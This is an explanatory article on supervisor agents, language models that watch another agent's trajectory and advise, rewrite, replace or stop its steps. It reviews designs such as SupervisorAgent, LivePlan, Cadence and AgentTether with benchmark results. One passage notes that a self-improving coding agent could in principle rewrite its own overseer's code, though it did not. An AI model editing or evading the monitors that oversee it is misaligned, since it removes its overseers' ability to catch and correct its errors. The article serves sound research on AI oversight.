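# Supervisor agents: language models that monitor another model's messages and change what it does

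## What a supervisor agent is

A supervisor agent is a language model, or a small system built around one, that reads what another language model writes and does during a task and judges whether something has gone wrong. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. With access to tools such as a command line or a web browser, it can work through a long task by itself, such as fixing a bug in a large code base. But it may also retry the same failing installation over and over, drift away from its instructions, or base all its later work on an early mistake. A supervisor agent is meant to catch these problems while there is still time to change what the model does.

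The arrangement has three parts. The *monitored agent* does the task. The *supervisor* reads the record of that work and raises a *flag*, a signal that a message, a step or the whole run has a problem. The *controller* is the program around the monitored agent that makes the change a flag requires. Any such change is called an *intervention*.

These parts work in a loop. Suppose a coding agent has tried four times to install a package that does not exist under that name. The supervisor reads the four attempts, judges that the agent is stuck, and raises a flag with a sentence of advice. The controller puts that sentence where the agent will read it. The agent then takes its next step, and after a while the supervisor reads again.

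A controller's mildest intervention is advice. It can also discard a step before the step takes effect, rewind the run to an earlier point, restart it, or stop it. The monitor in *AutoSOTA* (2026), a system that automates machine-learning research, uses several of these interventions. It may tell the agent to set up a software environment by hand after automatic setup fails, or to drop an unpromising fix and report failure. In some settings, it triggers a return to an earlier state that had passed validation. These interventions don't require rebuilding the monitored agent. *AgentTether* (2026) describes its controller as a light harness around the agent that leaves the agent's internal policy unmodified. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines its SupervisorAgent as a "meta-level control agent" that doesn't change the core logic of the agents it watches.

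### Agents, trajectories and contexts

A program can change what a model does without changing the model because of how agents work. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide by the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (LLMs are large language models). The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a command to run. The surrounding program runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

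The ordered record of all this is the *trajectory*. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, break it into steps with three parts each. With $u_i$ for step $i$, a run of $n$ steps is

$$\tau = (u_1, u_2, \dots, u_n), \qquad u_i = (t_i, a_i, o_i),$$

where $t_i$ is the model's reasoning at step $i$ (its "thought"), $a_i$ the action it takes and $o_i$ the observation that comes back. The trajectory is what a supervisor reads, and it can differ from what happened. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the case of a flight-booking agent whose transcript ends with the statement that the flight is booked. Whether a reservation exists in the airline's database is a separate matter, and a supervisor with access to the transcript alone cannot check it.

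The only information a model has about the run at any moment is its *context*, the tokens (words or pieces of words) from which it produces the next ones. It can use notes saved to a file only after reading them back in. The *context window* is the most text a model can take in at once, and Anthropic reports that a model's recall of what is in the window gets worse as the window fills. Programs that run agents for hours therefore often summarise the older material and start again from the summary, which can omit a supervisor's warning. The supervisor has a context window too, so on a long run it may have to work from a shortened record.

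The model's *weights* are the numbers that training sets, and they stay fixed while the agent works. With weights $\theta$ and context $c$, the model computes a probability $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ for every possible next token $x$, picks one, appends it to $c$, and repeats. If the controller inserts a message $g$, the probabilities become $p_\theta(x \mid c, g)$. The weights are the same, but the input differs, so the output can differ. After four failed installations and no comment, a fifth attempt is a likely continuation. After the same four failures and a sentence giving the package's new name, a command with the new name is likelier. Wang and colleagues describe the same change at the level of steps: guidance $g_k$ placed after step $k$ turns the trajectory into

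$$\tau' = (u_1, \dots, u_k, g_k, u_{k+1}, \dots),$$

and the agent produces every later step from $\tau'$.

A supervisor's message affects the agent only while it stays in the agent's context, so a new run of the same model starts without it. The message also only changes how likely the agent is to take each action, and the agent may read the advice and carry on as before. This is one reason to let the supervisor discard a step or end the run as well, since these work whether or not the agent cooperates.

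### The overseer in a self-improving coding agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, describe a system with all three parts. Their program solves coding problems and, between rounds of testing, edits its own source code to do better in the next round. A main agent receives the problem and hands pieces of it to sub-agents, including a coding agent and a reasoning agent. One round of self-editing can take the main agent about an hour without human direction, which is long enough for it to get stuck in loops or stray from the task.

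Robeyns and colleagues run a language model, which they call an asynchronous overseer, alongside the working agents. The program calls it in a parallel thread, every 30 seconds by default or when certain key events occur. At each call, the overseer receives the state of the whole system as text. This includes the call graph, a tree showing which agent called which sub-agent, with running times and costs, and the stream of messages, tool calls and tool results under each agent. The program truncates long entries to save space.

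The overseer then fills in a fixed form, recording whether the agents are making progress, whether any agent is looping, whether one needs a notification and what it should contain, and whether to cancel an agent, which ends its execution by force. The form also has fields for the timing of the next check and for notes to the overseer's next call, which would otherwise start with no memory of its earlier judgements. A notification goes into the receiving agent's running text, among its own reasoning and tool results.

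Under the overseer's prompt, which Robeyns and colleagues print in an appendix, the overseer should cancel agents sparingly, because a replacement sub-agent will often have to start the task from scratch, which is less efficient than steering the first one to a good end. The overseer must try at least once to notify an agent before cancelling it, and must send the parent agent a message explaining why. The prompt also includes a warning that some agents legitimately take a long time.

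The appendix includes a sample judgement that shows the escalation. A software-developer sub-agent has been looping while trying to install a program. An earlier notification had no effect, so the overseer cancels the sub-agent and tells the parent agent that it could start another with clearer instructions. The overseer also leaves a reminder in its notes to check how the parent responds to the cancellation.

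The paper by Robeyns and colleagues doesn't show how much the overseer helped. Over 15 rounds, the system's score rose from 17% to 53% on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. But the overseer was part of the system from the first version on, and the paper reports no comparison with it switched off. The overseer also had few chances to act on the test problems. Each problem had a time limit of 300 seconds, and the first version of the system took about 130 seconds on average, so the default schedule allows roughly four checks per problem, compared with about 120 in an hour of self-editing.

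The overseer's code was part of the code base that the agent could edit, so the agent could in principle have rewritten its own supervisor. None of the changes that Robeyns and colleagues list did this; nearly all of them concern tools for editing files and finding code. The researchers present the overseer as a safety measure, partly because its operators can prompt it to treat behaviours they choose as grounds for cancelling the agent. They add that such monitoring would clearly not be enough by itself for a system that also updated its own weights.

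### Designs that are easy to confuse with it

In this field, "supervisor" also often means an agent that assigns work to other agents. *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (2025) pairs a "supervisor" with a "coder". The supervisor turns a human user's instructions into directives for the coder and reviews what the coder produces. If the code fails, the supervisor receives the error message and issues new instructions. This supervisor does some checking, but the coder would have nothing to do without it. The self-improving coding agent contains both kinds of role. Its main agent is, in the words of its prompt, "just the router, delegator and orchestrator". Its overseer assigns no work, and the run would continue unmonitored if the overseer were removed.

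Supervision also differs from self-criticism, which many systems use by asking a model to reread its own answer and improve it. The model then reviews the answer from the same context that produced it, including any wrong assumptions. A supervisor has a separate context and can have a wider view. The overseer described above can detect that a sub-agent is repeating work that an earlier sub-agent finished. The sub-agent has little chance of detecting this, because the program discards each sub-agent's context once that sub-agent returns its result. An overseer can run on a different model from the agent it watches, but if both run on the same model, they may well miss the same mistakes.

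Finally, a filter judges a single message or action and does nothing more. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), the monitor is a fixed mathematical function that takes the sequence of an agent's tool calls and returns either "pass" or "block". It returns "block" at the first call that permanently breaks a contract, which is a written set of assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the agent's behaviour. Such a monitor is predictable and takes earlier calls into account, but it gives the agent no guidance for the rest of the run. The distinction between a filter and a supervisor is less clear in practice, since an agent whose call is blocked will often receive an error message and react to it.

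Some designs combine a filter's fixed rules with a supervisor's advice. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) use deterministic algorithms to detect problems by checking a graph of the agent's actions before each new action runs. The system consults an advisor for a correction only when these algorithms find a problem. They argue that a language model used as a judge makes its own errors, so putting one unpredictable model in charge of another compounds the instability. They add that a reliable judge may need tools to inspect the environment, which costs much more. However, fixed rules catch only the problems someone thought to write down, and they can miss mistaken reasoning that produces an ordinary sequence of actions.

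### Where the idea comes from

The name is older than language models. Engineers have long used the term *supervisory control* for the work of a person who oversees a largely automatic process, such as a power plant or an aircraft on autopilot. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term to an analogy with managing people, in which a supervisor gives general directions and staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary form. Their simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to reopen the closing doors. They describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*,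 adds a step between monitoring and intervening for discovering when the machine has failed or finished, which is what a flag does in a supervisor agent.

In this older work, a human watches a machine. A supervisor agent takes over the watching and some of the intervening, while people still set the goals. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with coding agents and revised Sheridan's cycle to fit what they saw. When they applied the revised cycle to public discussions on Reddit, they found signs of this handover in developers who passed part of the supervisory work to other agents.

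*Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Talebirad and Nadiri, 2023) contains an early proposal for a language-model supervisor. Each agent's description lists the other agents it has the authority to halt. A "Supervisor Agent" would review the main agent's recent activity, detect that it has fallen into a loop or left its task, and order it to stop and change course. The proposal was meant for Auto-GPT, an experimental open-source agent built on GPT-4 that was prone to getting stuck in loops. The paper also proposes a filter, an agent without memory that judges each sensitive operation separately. Talebirad and Nadiri ran no experiments on either, and they claim only that a supervisor could reduce the looping.

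### Measuring the flags

A supervisor can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is a flag raised when nothing is wrong, such as a report of a loop when the agent is only waiting for a slow test to finish. A *miss* is a real problem that the supervisor doesn't flag, such as an agent editing the wrong file. False alarms matter as well as misses because they can disturb a run that was going well.

*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common problems are. Suppose 50 runs out of 1,000 go wrong, and a supervisor flags 40 of those 50 along with 95 of the 950 good runs. It has caught 80% of the problems and flagged only 10% of the good runs, but its precision is 40 out of 135, about 30%, so most of its flags are false alarms. If 500 of the 1,000 runs went wrong, a supervisor with the same rates would flag 400 bad runs and 50 good ones, and its precision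 would be 89%.

Many monitors give a score for how risky a run looks, and someone then has to choose the score above which a flag goes up. *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the scores without fixing that threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad run as riskier than a random good one, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{bad}} > s_{\text{good}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{\text{bad}} = s_{\text{good}}).$$

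Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a monitor gives two bad runs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three good runs scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a bad run with a good one. The bad run has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because AUROC compares runs pair by pair, it doesn't reflect how rare the bad ones are. When bad runs are rare, a monitor with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms.

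Supervisors also differ in whether the agent waits for their verdict. Under *synchronous* supervision, the agent waits. Cadence, the monitor that Wang and colleagues built for coding agents, reads a proposed command before it runs. Under *asynchronous* supervision, the agent keeps working while the supervisor prepares its verdict. The overseer that checks every 30 seconds works this way, as does Wink, another monitor for coding agents. Waiting slows the agent at every check, but an agent that keeps working may do something serious between checks, such as deleting a file, before the supervisor flags it.

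## Supervisors of a single working agent: designs tested on benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic check of each result. To test a supervisor on one, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks with and without supervision. They compare how many tasks it completes and how many tokens it uses, since model providers charge by the token. SupervisorAgent, LivePlan, Cadence and AgentTether have all been tested this way. In all four designs, the agent waits while the supervisor works. The designs differ in what triggers the supervisor to check the agent and how much the supervisor may intervene afterwards.

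### SupervisorAgent: the same accuracy for fewer tokens

Lin and colleagues wanted a supervisor that saves more than it costs. Calling a language model after every step would eat up the savings, so SupervisorAgent starts with a filter made of ordinary code. After each step, the filter tests three conditions in order and stops at the first that holds:

1. The step ended in an error, such as a failed tool call.
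2. The agent may be wasting effort. The filter raises this suspicion at every eighth step, and also when the last five tool calls are identical.
3. The observation that a tool returned is longer than 3,000 characters.

If no condition holds, the run goes on without a call to the supervisor. Otherwise the supervisor, a language model, receives the overall task, the agent's own part of it, a record of the agent's recent actions and a summary of the latest step. When the filter suspects wasted effort, the supervisor also receives the record of every other agent in the system. It then chooses one of four actions, and the trigger limits the choice:

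- *Approve* lets the agent carry on. The supervisor may choose this only for suspected waste.
- *Provide guidance* adds a hint to the end of the observation. It is available for errors and for suspected waste.
- *Correct observation* replaces the observation with a rewritten version and a note saying so. It is available for errors, and it is the only action for overlong text.
- *Run verification* passes a question to a separate agent with its own tools and adds the findings to the observation. It is available only for errors.

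When the supervisor suspects waste, it is prompted to compare how much work it would take to finish with the inefficient method and to start again with a better one. For instance, an agent on page 10 of a 13-page table should usually carry on. The controller allows at most two guidance messages per sub-task so that the supervisor cannot keep correcting an unresponsive agent.

The main test was GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants at three levels of difficulty. The working system was Smolagent, in which a manager agent hands searches to sub-agents. One GAIA question comes with a photograph of dogs in harnesses and asks which meat appears in a story added to the harness maker's website on 8 December 2022. On this question, without supervision, the manager started three search agents in turn. They paged through a blog, tried archived copies of the site and searched social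 media, but the run ended with no answer.

In the supervised run, a search agent was paging through an 82-page blog when the filter triggered the supervisor, which told the agent to search for the date instead. At a later check, the supervisor approved what the agent was doing. After the agent finished, the supervisor cut its report to the manager from 47,902 characters to 1,438, keeping the answer, bacon. The example makes the supervisor look somewhat more useful than it was, because the unsupervised run had searched a different brand's website, while the supervised agent was already on the right site when it received the advice.

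On the whole benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as both the working model and the supervisor, the results were as follows.

| GAIA level | Accuracy, unsupervised | Accuracy, supervised | Tokens per question, unsupervised | Tokens per question, supervised | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 62.26% | 62.26% | 298,510 | 258,280 | −13.48% |
| 2 | 53.49% | 51.16% | 619,590 | 404,960 | −34.64% |
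| 3 (hardest) | 19.23% | 26.92% | 691,330 | 489,220 | −29.23% |
| All | 50.91% | 50.91% | 527,760 | 371,120 | −29.68% |

The percentages correspond to 84 correct answers out of 165 in both conditions. With supervision, the agent answered two fewer questions correctly at Level 2 and two more at Level 3, differences small enough that they could easily be chance. The reduction in token use is much larger, even including the supervisor's own use, which is about 57,000 of the 371,000 tokens per question.

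To find out where the saving came from, Lin and colleagues switched off one function at a time. Without the rewriting of long observations, the saving fell from 29.68% to 15.96%, so rewriting accounts for nearly half of it. That makes sense, because an agent's context carries each observation into later steps, and a long web page uses tokens again at every step. Accuracy fell to 47.88% without error correction and to 48.48% without guidance. Those are losses of five and four questions, which is weak evidence that either function helps the agent find answers.

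Rewriting accounts for almost all of the time the supervisor adds. Time per question rose from 234 to 321 seconds with the full system, but only to 236 seconds without rewriting. The agent also loses whatever the supervisor leaves out. Lin and colleagues found that apparent clutter, such as the structure of a web page or a notice that text has been cut off, helps an agent decide what to do next, and that overly aggressive cleaning can hurt its performance. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the score fell slightly, from 81.08 to 79.80.

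SupervisorAgent only loosely counts as a supervisor of a single working agent. It reviews one agent's step at a time, but Smolagent is a system of several agents, and some of the text that the supervisor shortens is sub-agents' reports to their manager.

### LivePlan: rules that watch the order of work

Fixing a software bug follows a more predictable order than doing research on the web. LivePlan, the system in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, uses this by sorting the agent's actions into phases: finding the bug, reproducing it, patching the code and validating the patch. Before each action runs, LivePlan uses fixed rules to check for ten kinds of problems.

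Some of these signs are serious enough that the controller discards the action and gives the agent advice instead, up to five times in a row. They include editing code before locating the bug, finishing without a patch, submitting an untested patch and looping. For milder signs, such as more than seven consecutive steps in one phase, the controller lets the action go ahead and gives the advice afterwards. A long search can mean that the agent is lost, but a bug that spans several files may require one. A language model writes the advice at most once every five steps. In between, the agent gets a stock message for the type of trouble.

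The researchers tested LivePlan on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software issues than SWE-bench Verified. LivePlan raised the share of solved tasks from 21.76% to 34.09% with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, from 13.17% to 28.41% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 52.5% to 57.95% with MiniMax-M2.5. When the researchers removed the rules and let the advisor comment every five steps, the agents solved 28.79%, 26.14% and 54.54% of the tasks, respectively.

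With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the periodic advisor rescued 42 tasks that the agent had failed alone, slightly more than LivePlan's 38. But it also lost 11 tasks that the agent had solved alone, while LivePlan lost only 2. With DeepSeek-V3, the advisor lost 16 such tasks and LivePlan lost 2. Most of LivePlan's advantage therefore comes from causing fewer failures on tasks the agent could solve alone.

An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so luck explains some of these changes. When the researchers kept only the tasks on which two unsupervised runs had the same outcome, LivePlan's gains shrank from 12.33, 15.24 and 5.45 percentage points to 7.21, 9.86 and 3.42. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, its lead over the periodic advisor almost disappeared (18.78% against 18.31%). This filter also removes borderline tasks, which may be the easiest for a supervisor to help with, so the smaller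 figures could understate the effect.

### Cadence: more checks when a run goes badly

In a preliminary study of what fixed rules miss, Wang and colleagues ran LivePlan on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, another set of real software issues. The agent failed 152 tasks, and LivePlan never intervened in 35 of them. In those 35, the agent had gone through the phases in order but had changed the wrong code, written a faulty fix or repaired only part of the problem.

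A monitor that checks at fixed intervals can catch such errors, but the interval is hard to choose. Wang and colleagues tried several with GPT-5-mini as the agent and GPT-5.2 as the monitor. Of the 155 tasks the agent had failed alone, it solved 23.87% with a check every 3 steps and only 14.19% with a check every 15. On the 145 tasks it had solved alone, the interval made little difference, and the agent solved at least 88.28% at every setting. Frequent checks help runs that are in trouble but mostly waste tokens on the others, and the monitor can't identify the troubled runs in advance.

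Cadence uses its own verdicts to estimate this. At each inspection, the monitor reads the issue, its recent guidance, the steps since the last inspection and the agent's proposed next action. It then returns guidance and one of two verdicts. An *advisory* verdict means the run is on track or has only small faults. The proposed action runs, and the guidance follows it. A *replacement* verdict means the agent is stuck, is repeating a failed approach or is about to make things worse. The controller discards the proposed action, and the agent writes a new one with the guidance in its context. Both verdicts come with guidance, so even a healthy run receives a message at every inspection.

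The verdict also sets the waiting time until the next inspection. With $I$ for the current interval in steps, $I_{\text{base}}$ for the starting interval, $\delta$ for the growth step and $I_{\max}$ for the longest interval allowed, the rule is

$$I \leftarrow \begin{cases} \min(I + \delta,\ I_{\max}) & \text{after an advisory verdict,} \\ I_{\text{base}} & \text{after a replacement verdict.} \end{cases}$$

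Wang and colleagues set $I_{\text{base}} = 5$, $\delta = 2$ and $I_{\max} = 20$. A run might then go like this:

| Inspection at step | Verdict | New interval | Next inspection at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | advisory | 5 + 2 = 7 | 12 |
| 12 | advisory | 7 + 2 = 9 | 21 |
| 21 | replacement | back to 5 | 26 |
| 26 | advisory | 5 + 2 = 7 | 33 |

At step 21 the agent writes a substitute step, and the monitor next inspects the run at step 26. If every verdict had been advisory, the inspections would have come at steps 5, 12, 21, 32, 45, 60, 77 and 96. The interval would have reached its maximum of 20 only after step 96, and few runs last that long. In the main experiment, runs averaged about 46 steps and 6 inspections with one agent program, and about 29 steps and 4 inspections with the other.

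That experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model and GPT-5.2 as the monitor. Wang and colleagues ran the agent's model in two programs: mini-swe-agent, which gives it only a command line, and Moatless, which gives it 11 structured tools. The monitors that run at fixed intervals follow Wink's design, except that the agent waits for their guidance.

| Monitor | Tasks solved, mini-swe-agent | Tasks solved, Moatless |
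|---|---|---|
| None | 17.00% | 24.00% |
| Rules with stock messages | 24.00% | 25.67% |
| LivePlan | 26.67% | 35.33% |
| Check every 3 steps | 33.33% | 33.00% |
| Check every 5 steps | 34.00% | 30.67% |
| Check every 7 steps | 26.33% | 31.00% |
| Cadence | 42.33% | 39.67% |

Cadence came first with both programs, but its 13-task lead over LivePlan on Moatless could be chance (p = 0.12). On mini-swe-agent, LivePlan did worse than a check every five steps, the opposite of what its developers had found. This may be partly because free-form shell commands are harder for rules to sort into phases than calls to named tools are. Each team found that its own design was the best, so a comparison by a third group would be stronger evidence than either team's.

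Cadence lowered total token use from 1.42 to 1.03 million per task with mini-swe-agent, because the agent took fewer unproductive steps, but raised it from 0.32 to 0.48 million with Moatless. These totals count all tokens equally, even though a token from GPT-5.2 costs more than one from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The adaptive schedule saves inspections but contributes less to the success rate than the design suggests. When Wang and colleagues kept the two verdicts but fixed the interval at five steps, the agent solved 42.00% of the tasks, almost the same as with full Cadence, but with 8.0 inspections per task instead of 5.9. At an interval of three steps, it solved 45.67% with 12.5 inspections, though the success rate was not significantly higher than with full Cadence (p = 0.24). At an interval of seven steps, it solved only 33.33% with 5.1 inspections, so the adaptive schedule makes better use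 of a small number of checks.

The ability to discard a step seems to matter more. When the monitor checked every five steps, it reached 34.00% if it could only advise and 42.00% if it could also replace steps. Under Cadence's own schedule, it reached 35.00% with only advice and 38.00% with only replacement. Two experts read the 246 successful runs from both programs and judged that 112 would probably have failed without the monitor. A replacement was decisive in 88 of those 112.

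The experts then sorted 284 failed runs by their main cause. They held the monitor responsible for 57.7% of them: it misread the cause of the bug in 76 runs, found the cause but gave poor instructions in 65, and had not yet made its first inspection when the agent finished in 23. In the largest group, 112 runs, the agent accepted good guidance but carried out only part of it. The LivePlan team reports the same problem in nearly all the tasks that LivePlan lost.

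### AgentTether: keeping a correction in force

An agent may follow advice at first and then stop. *AgentTether* tracks this in 173 runs in which an agent retried a failed task with written instructions about what to change. Right after receiving the instructions, the agent was following them in 99% of runs. By the fifth tool call it had broken at least one in 29% of runs, and by the thirteenth in about half. The system therefore repeats the relevant part of the instructions when the agent departs from them.

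AgentTether works in two stages. After a failed run, it looks for the decision that caused the failure and writes guidance for the next attempt. During that attempt, the controller checks the agent at two moments: when a tool has returned a result that the agent hasn't seen yet, and when the agent has written a reply that the program hasn't accepted yet. It looks for four signals:

- *Loop repetition*: the agent calls the same tool again with identical arguments.
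- *Intent drift*: the agent's action has moved away from the task and the guidance. The controller turns both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and measures how different they are. It tolerates the least difference for destructive actions (a threshold of 0.35) and the most for gathering information (0.55). A language model confirms the high-risk cases.
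- *Expectation deviation*: the agent has not taken a corrective action that the guidance calls for, or it attempts a destructive action that the guidance doesn't call for.
- *Structural check*: corrective actions are still missing after the run has made some progress, or just before the agent submits its work.

The controller intervenes only if it has a signal, the guidance or the record of earlier attempts supports intervening, and some time has passed since the last intervention. It then picks the least disruptive response available. The mildest is a sentence at the end of a tool's result. A stronger one, for an agent that is about to finish too early, is a message in the user's role that sends the agent back to work. After an expected change to the data, the controller reacts only to loops. It stops intervening once the agent has completed all the expected corrections.

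The test used τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a bank under each company's rules. With Qwen3.7-max as its model, the agent failed 123 of 261 tasks, and it got up to three more attempts at each. Retrying alone solved 53 of the 123 (43.09%). When the agent first wrote a critique of its failed run, it solved 55. Guidance from AgentTether's analysis raised the number to 74 (60.16%), and adding supervision during the new attempts raised it to 85 (69.11%).

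Supervision during the run therefore produced a net gain of 11 solved tasks. It solved 16 that guidance alone had not and failed 5 that guidance alone had solved. Almost all of the gain came from the bank tasks, which are long and have strict rules (13 gained, 3 lost, p = 0.021). The controller intervened 29.3 times per task on average in the three lost bank tasks, compared with 11.3 times in the gained ones. In the lost tasks, it kept warning the agent around an action that the task required, and the agent made new plans instead of going ahead.

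The agent had already failed every task in this test once, so the results can't show how often AgentTether would spoil a first attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. The procedure also depended on the benchmark's checker to decide which tasks needed another attempt, and a real bank would often have no such checker.

### From a hint to a takeover

These four designs cover most of what a controller can do, but two other systems go further. In *Stop Going in Circles* (2026), a fast agent called Jev normally makes the decisions. When its run begins to repeat itself, a language model takes over for two actions, then hands control back without testing whether the problem is gone. If the repetition returns later, the language model takes over again. *DischargeBench* (2026) simulates conversations in which a model explains to patients what to do after they leave hospital. Its supervisor can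 give the simulated patient an instruction for a single turn or discard a turn so that neither side sees it. If a turn still has a severe fault after the maximum number of retries, the supervisor ends the simulation.

| Intervention | What changes | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | The agent's step stands, and advice follows it | SupervisorAgent, LivePlan, Cadence, AgentTether |
| Instruction for one turn | The agent's standing instructions gain a line, which then disappears | *DischargeBench* |
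| Rewritten observation | The agent reads the supervisor's version of a tool's result | SupervisorAgent |
| Refused ending | A new message sends the agent back to work | AgentTether |
| Replacement | The proposed step has no effect, and the agent writes another | LivePlan, Cadence, *DischargeBench* |
| Takeover | Another model chooses the next actions | *Stop Going in Circles* |
| Stop | The run ends | *DischargeBench* |

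The supervisor's accuracy matters more when its interventions are stronger. An agent can ignore a mistaken hint, but it has little defence against a mistaken rewrite because it never sees the original text.

LivePlan and Cadence inspect an action before it runs, so they can prevent it. SupervisorAgent reacts after a tool has returned its result, as does AgentTether in most cases. If an agent closes the wrong customer's account, a warning after the fact may help it repair the damage but comes too late to prevent the closure.

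### How much of the gain is help from a stronger model

Cadence's rise from 17.00% to 42.33% came from pairing Gemini 2.5 Flash with GPT-5.2, a stronger model. Some of that gain may come from the stronger model solving parts of the task rather than noticing that a run has gone wrong.

An example from Wang and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate catching an agent's errors from helping it solve the task. Django, a framework for building websites, deletes database records by a standard route or a fast one. The agent had put its fix in the standard route, but the records in the bug report go through the fast one. The monitor, Cadence, blocked the agent's submission and told it to put the fix in the fast route, and the agent then solved the task. Cadence did a supervisor's job by catching a real error before it took effect, but it also supplied a large part of the answer.

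GPT-5.2 may have been trained on the fixes for some SWE-bench Lite issues, since they come from public projects. Wang and colleagues reply that all the monitors in their comparison use the same model, so any such advantage is the same for each. This reasonably defends the ranking of monitors, but not the gain over the unsupervised agent, which had no access to anything GPT-5.2 had memorized.

The gain also shrank as the agent improved. With GPT-5.2 always as the monitor and mini-swe-agent as the program, the results were:

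| Agent's model | Tasks solved alone | Tasks solved with Cadence | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.00% | 42.33% | 25.33 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 37.67% | 52.67% | 15.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.33% | 53.00% | 4.67 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that run length explains part of this. GPT-5-mini finishes its tasks in fewer steps, so Cadence inspected it only 3.2 times per task, compared with 5.9 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another possible explanation is that the monitor mainly supplies ability that the agent lacks. The choice of monitor also mattered. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the score was 37.33% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the monitor and 33.33% when DeepSeek V4 Pro was. Wang and colleagues argue that reviewing a short stretch of another model's work is easier for a model than solving the whole problem, but they agree that the monitor must still be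 capable.

The most useful missing number is the share of the 300 tasks that GPT-5.2 solves by itself. If that share is far above 42%, an operator who can afford GPT-5.2 would do better to have it do the tasks directly. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison for a related system called ARIA, a small controller that decides whether an agent running on a cheap model should get advice from a stronger one. ARIA makes this decision at certain moments, such as when progress stalls or just before the agent delivers its work. It learned from earlier runs when the advice is worth its price.

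On software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the cheap model (Gemini 3 Flash) solved 18% alone, the strong one (Gemini 3.1 Pro) solved 62% alone, and the cheap one with ARIA's selective advice solved 48%. The advice therefore closed about two thirds of the gap:

$$\frac{48 - 18}{62 - 18} \approx 0.68.$$

It did so at about half the cost of using the strong model throughout, $22.09 against $45.90 for the test. RouteLLM, which picks one of the two models before each task starts, did less well for a similar sum, solving 30% of tasks for $25.03. ARIA also had a better balance of success and cost than a similar amount of advice given at random moments, so the timing of the advice has some value. The strong model working alone still solved the most tasks, so the advantage of advice in this experiment was its lower cost.

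*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* goes further and calls a stronger advisor a prerequisite, because an equal one offers nothing the agent couldn't work out for itself. That seems overstated, since a supervisor can also have information that the agent lacks. When GPT-5.4 was the agent in *AgentTether*'s bank tasks, its supervisor was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is not obviously the stronger model. Retrying alone solved about 17% of the failed tasks, while the full system solved 65%. Most of that gain came from the analysis between attempts, which could use the whole failed run and evidence of how it had failed. Supervision during the run added less than 5 percentage points.

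Weaker agents don't always make better use of advice. In *Opera* (2026), a critic model writes notes for coding agents while they work. With these notes, stronger agents solved more of the tasks they had never solved alone than weaker agents did, but they also failed more of the tasks they had always solved. Weaker agents rarely lost such tasks. This can fit with the shrinking gains in Cadence, because a strong agent has fewer failures left to rescue and more successes to lose. Suppose a weak agent solves 20 of 100 tasks, and advice rescues 30% of its failures and spoils 5% of its successes. It gains 24 tasks and loses 1, for a net gain of 23. If a strong agent solves 60, and advice rescues 40% of its failures and spoils 15% of its successes, it gains 16 and loses 9, for a net gain of only 7 despite its higher rescue rate.

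Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 (the monitor in Cadence's main test) are all much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The large gains in these experiments may therefore be weak evidence about today's best agents, which have no clearly stronger model to supervise them. The closest match is the test of SupervisorAgent on GAIA, in which GPT-4.1 supervised GPT-4.1. Supervision lowered the cost of that work without changing the number of correct answers.

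## Supervisors in groups of agents

Many systems divide a task among several agents that send each other messages. Each message becomes part of the receiving agent's context, and the receiver often can't check it. If a search agent reports the wrong date for an event, a planning agent that never saw the search results will plan around that date. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) adds that an error gains authority each time an agent relays it.

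Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how far errors travel. They ran the same group on the same question with and without an added error, and scored how much each agent's input and output changed. For a chain of three agents and one type of error, their model reduces to

$$y = m_3\, m_2\, m_1\, z,$$

where $z$ is the change in the first agent's input, $m_i$ is the share of a change that agent $i$ passes on, and $y$ is the change in the final answer. If each agent passes on 90%, about 73% of the change reaches the end. If each passes on half, about 13% does. When an agent reads messages from several others, the contributions along each path add up. The full model covers four types of error. It ranked the experimental conditions by how strongly errors would affect the answer, and this ranking was close to the measured one (an average rank correlation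 of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match).

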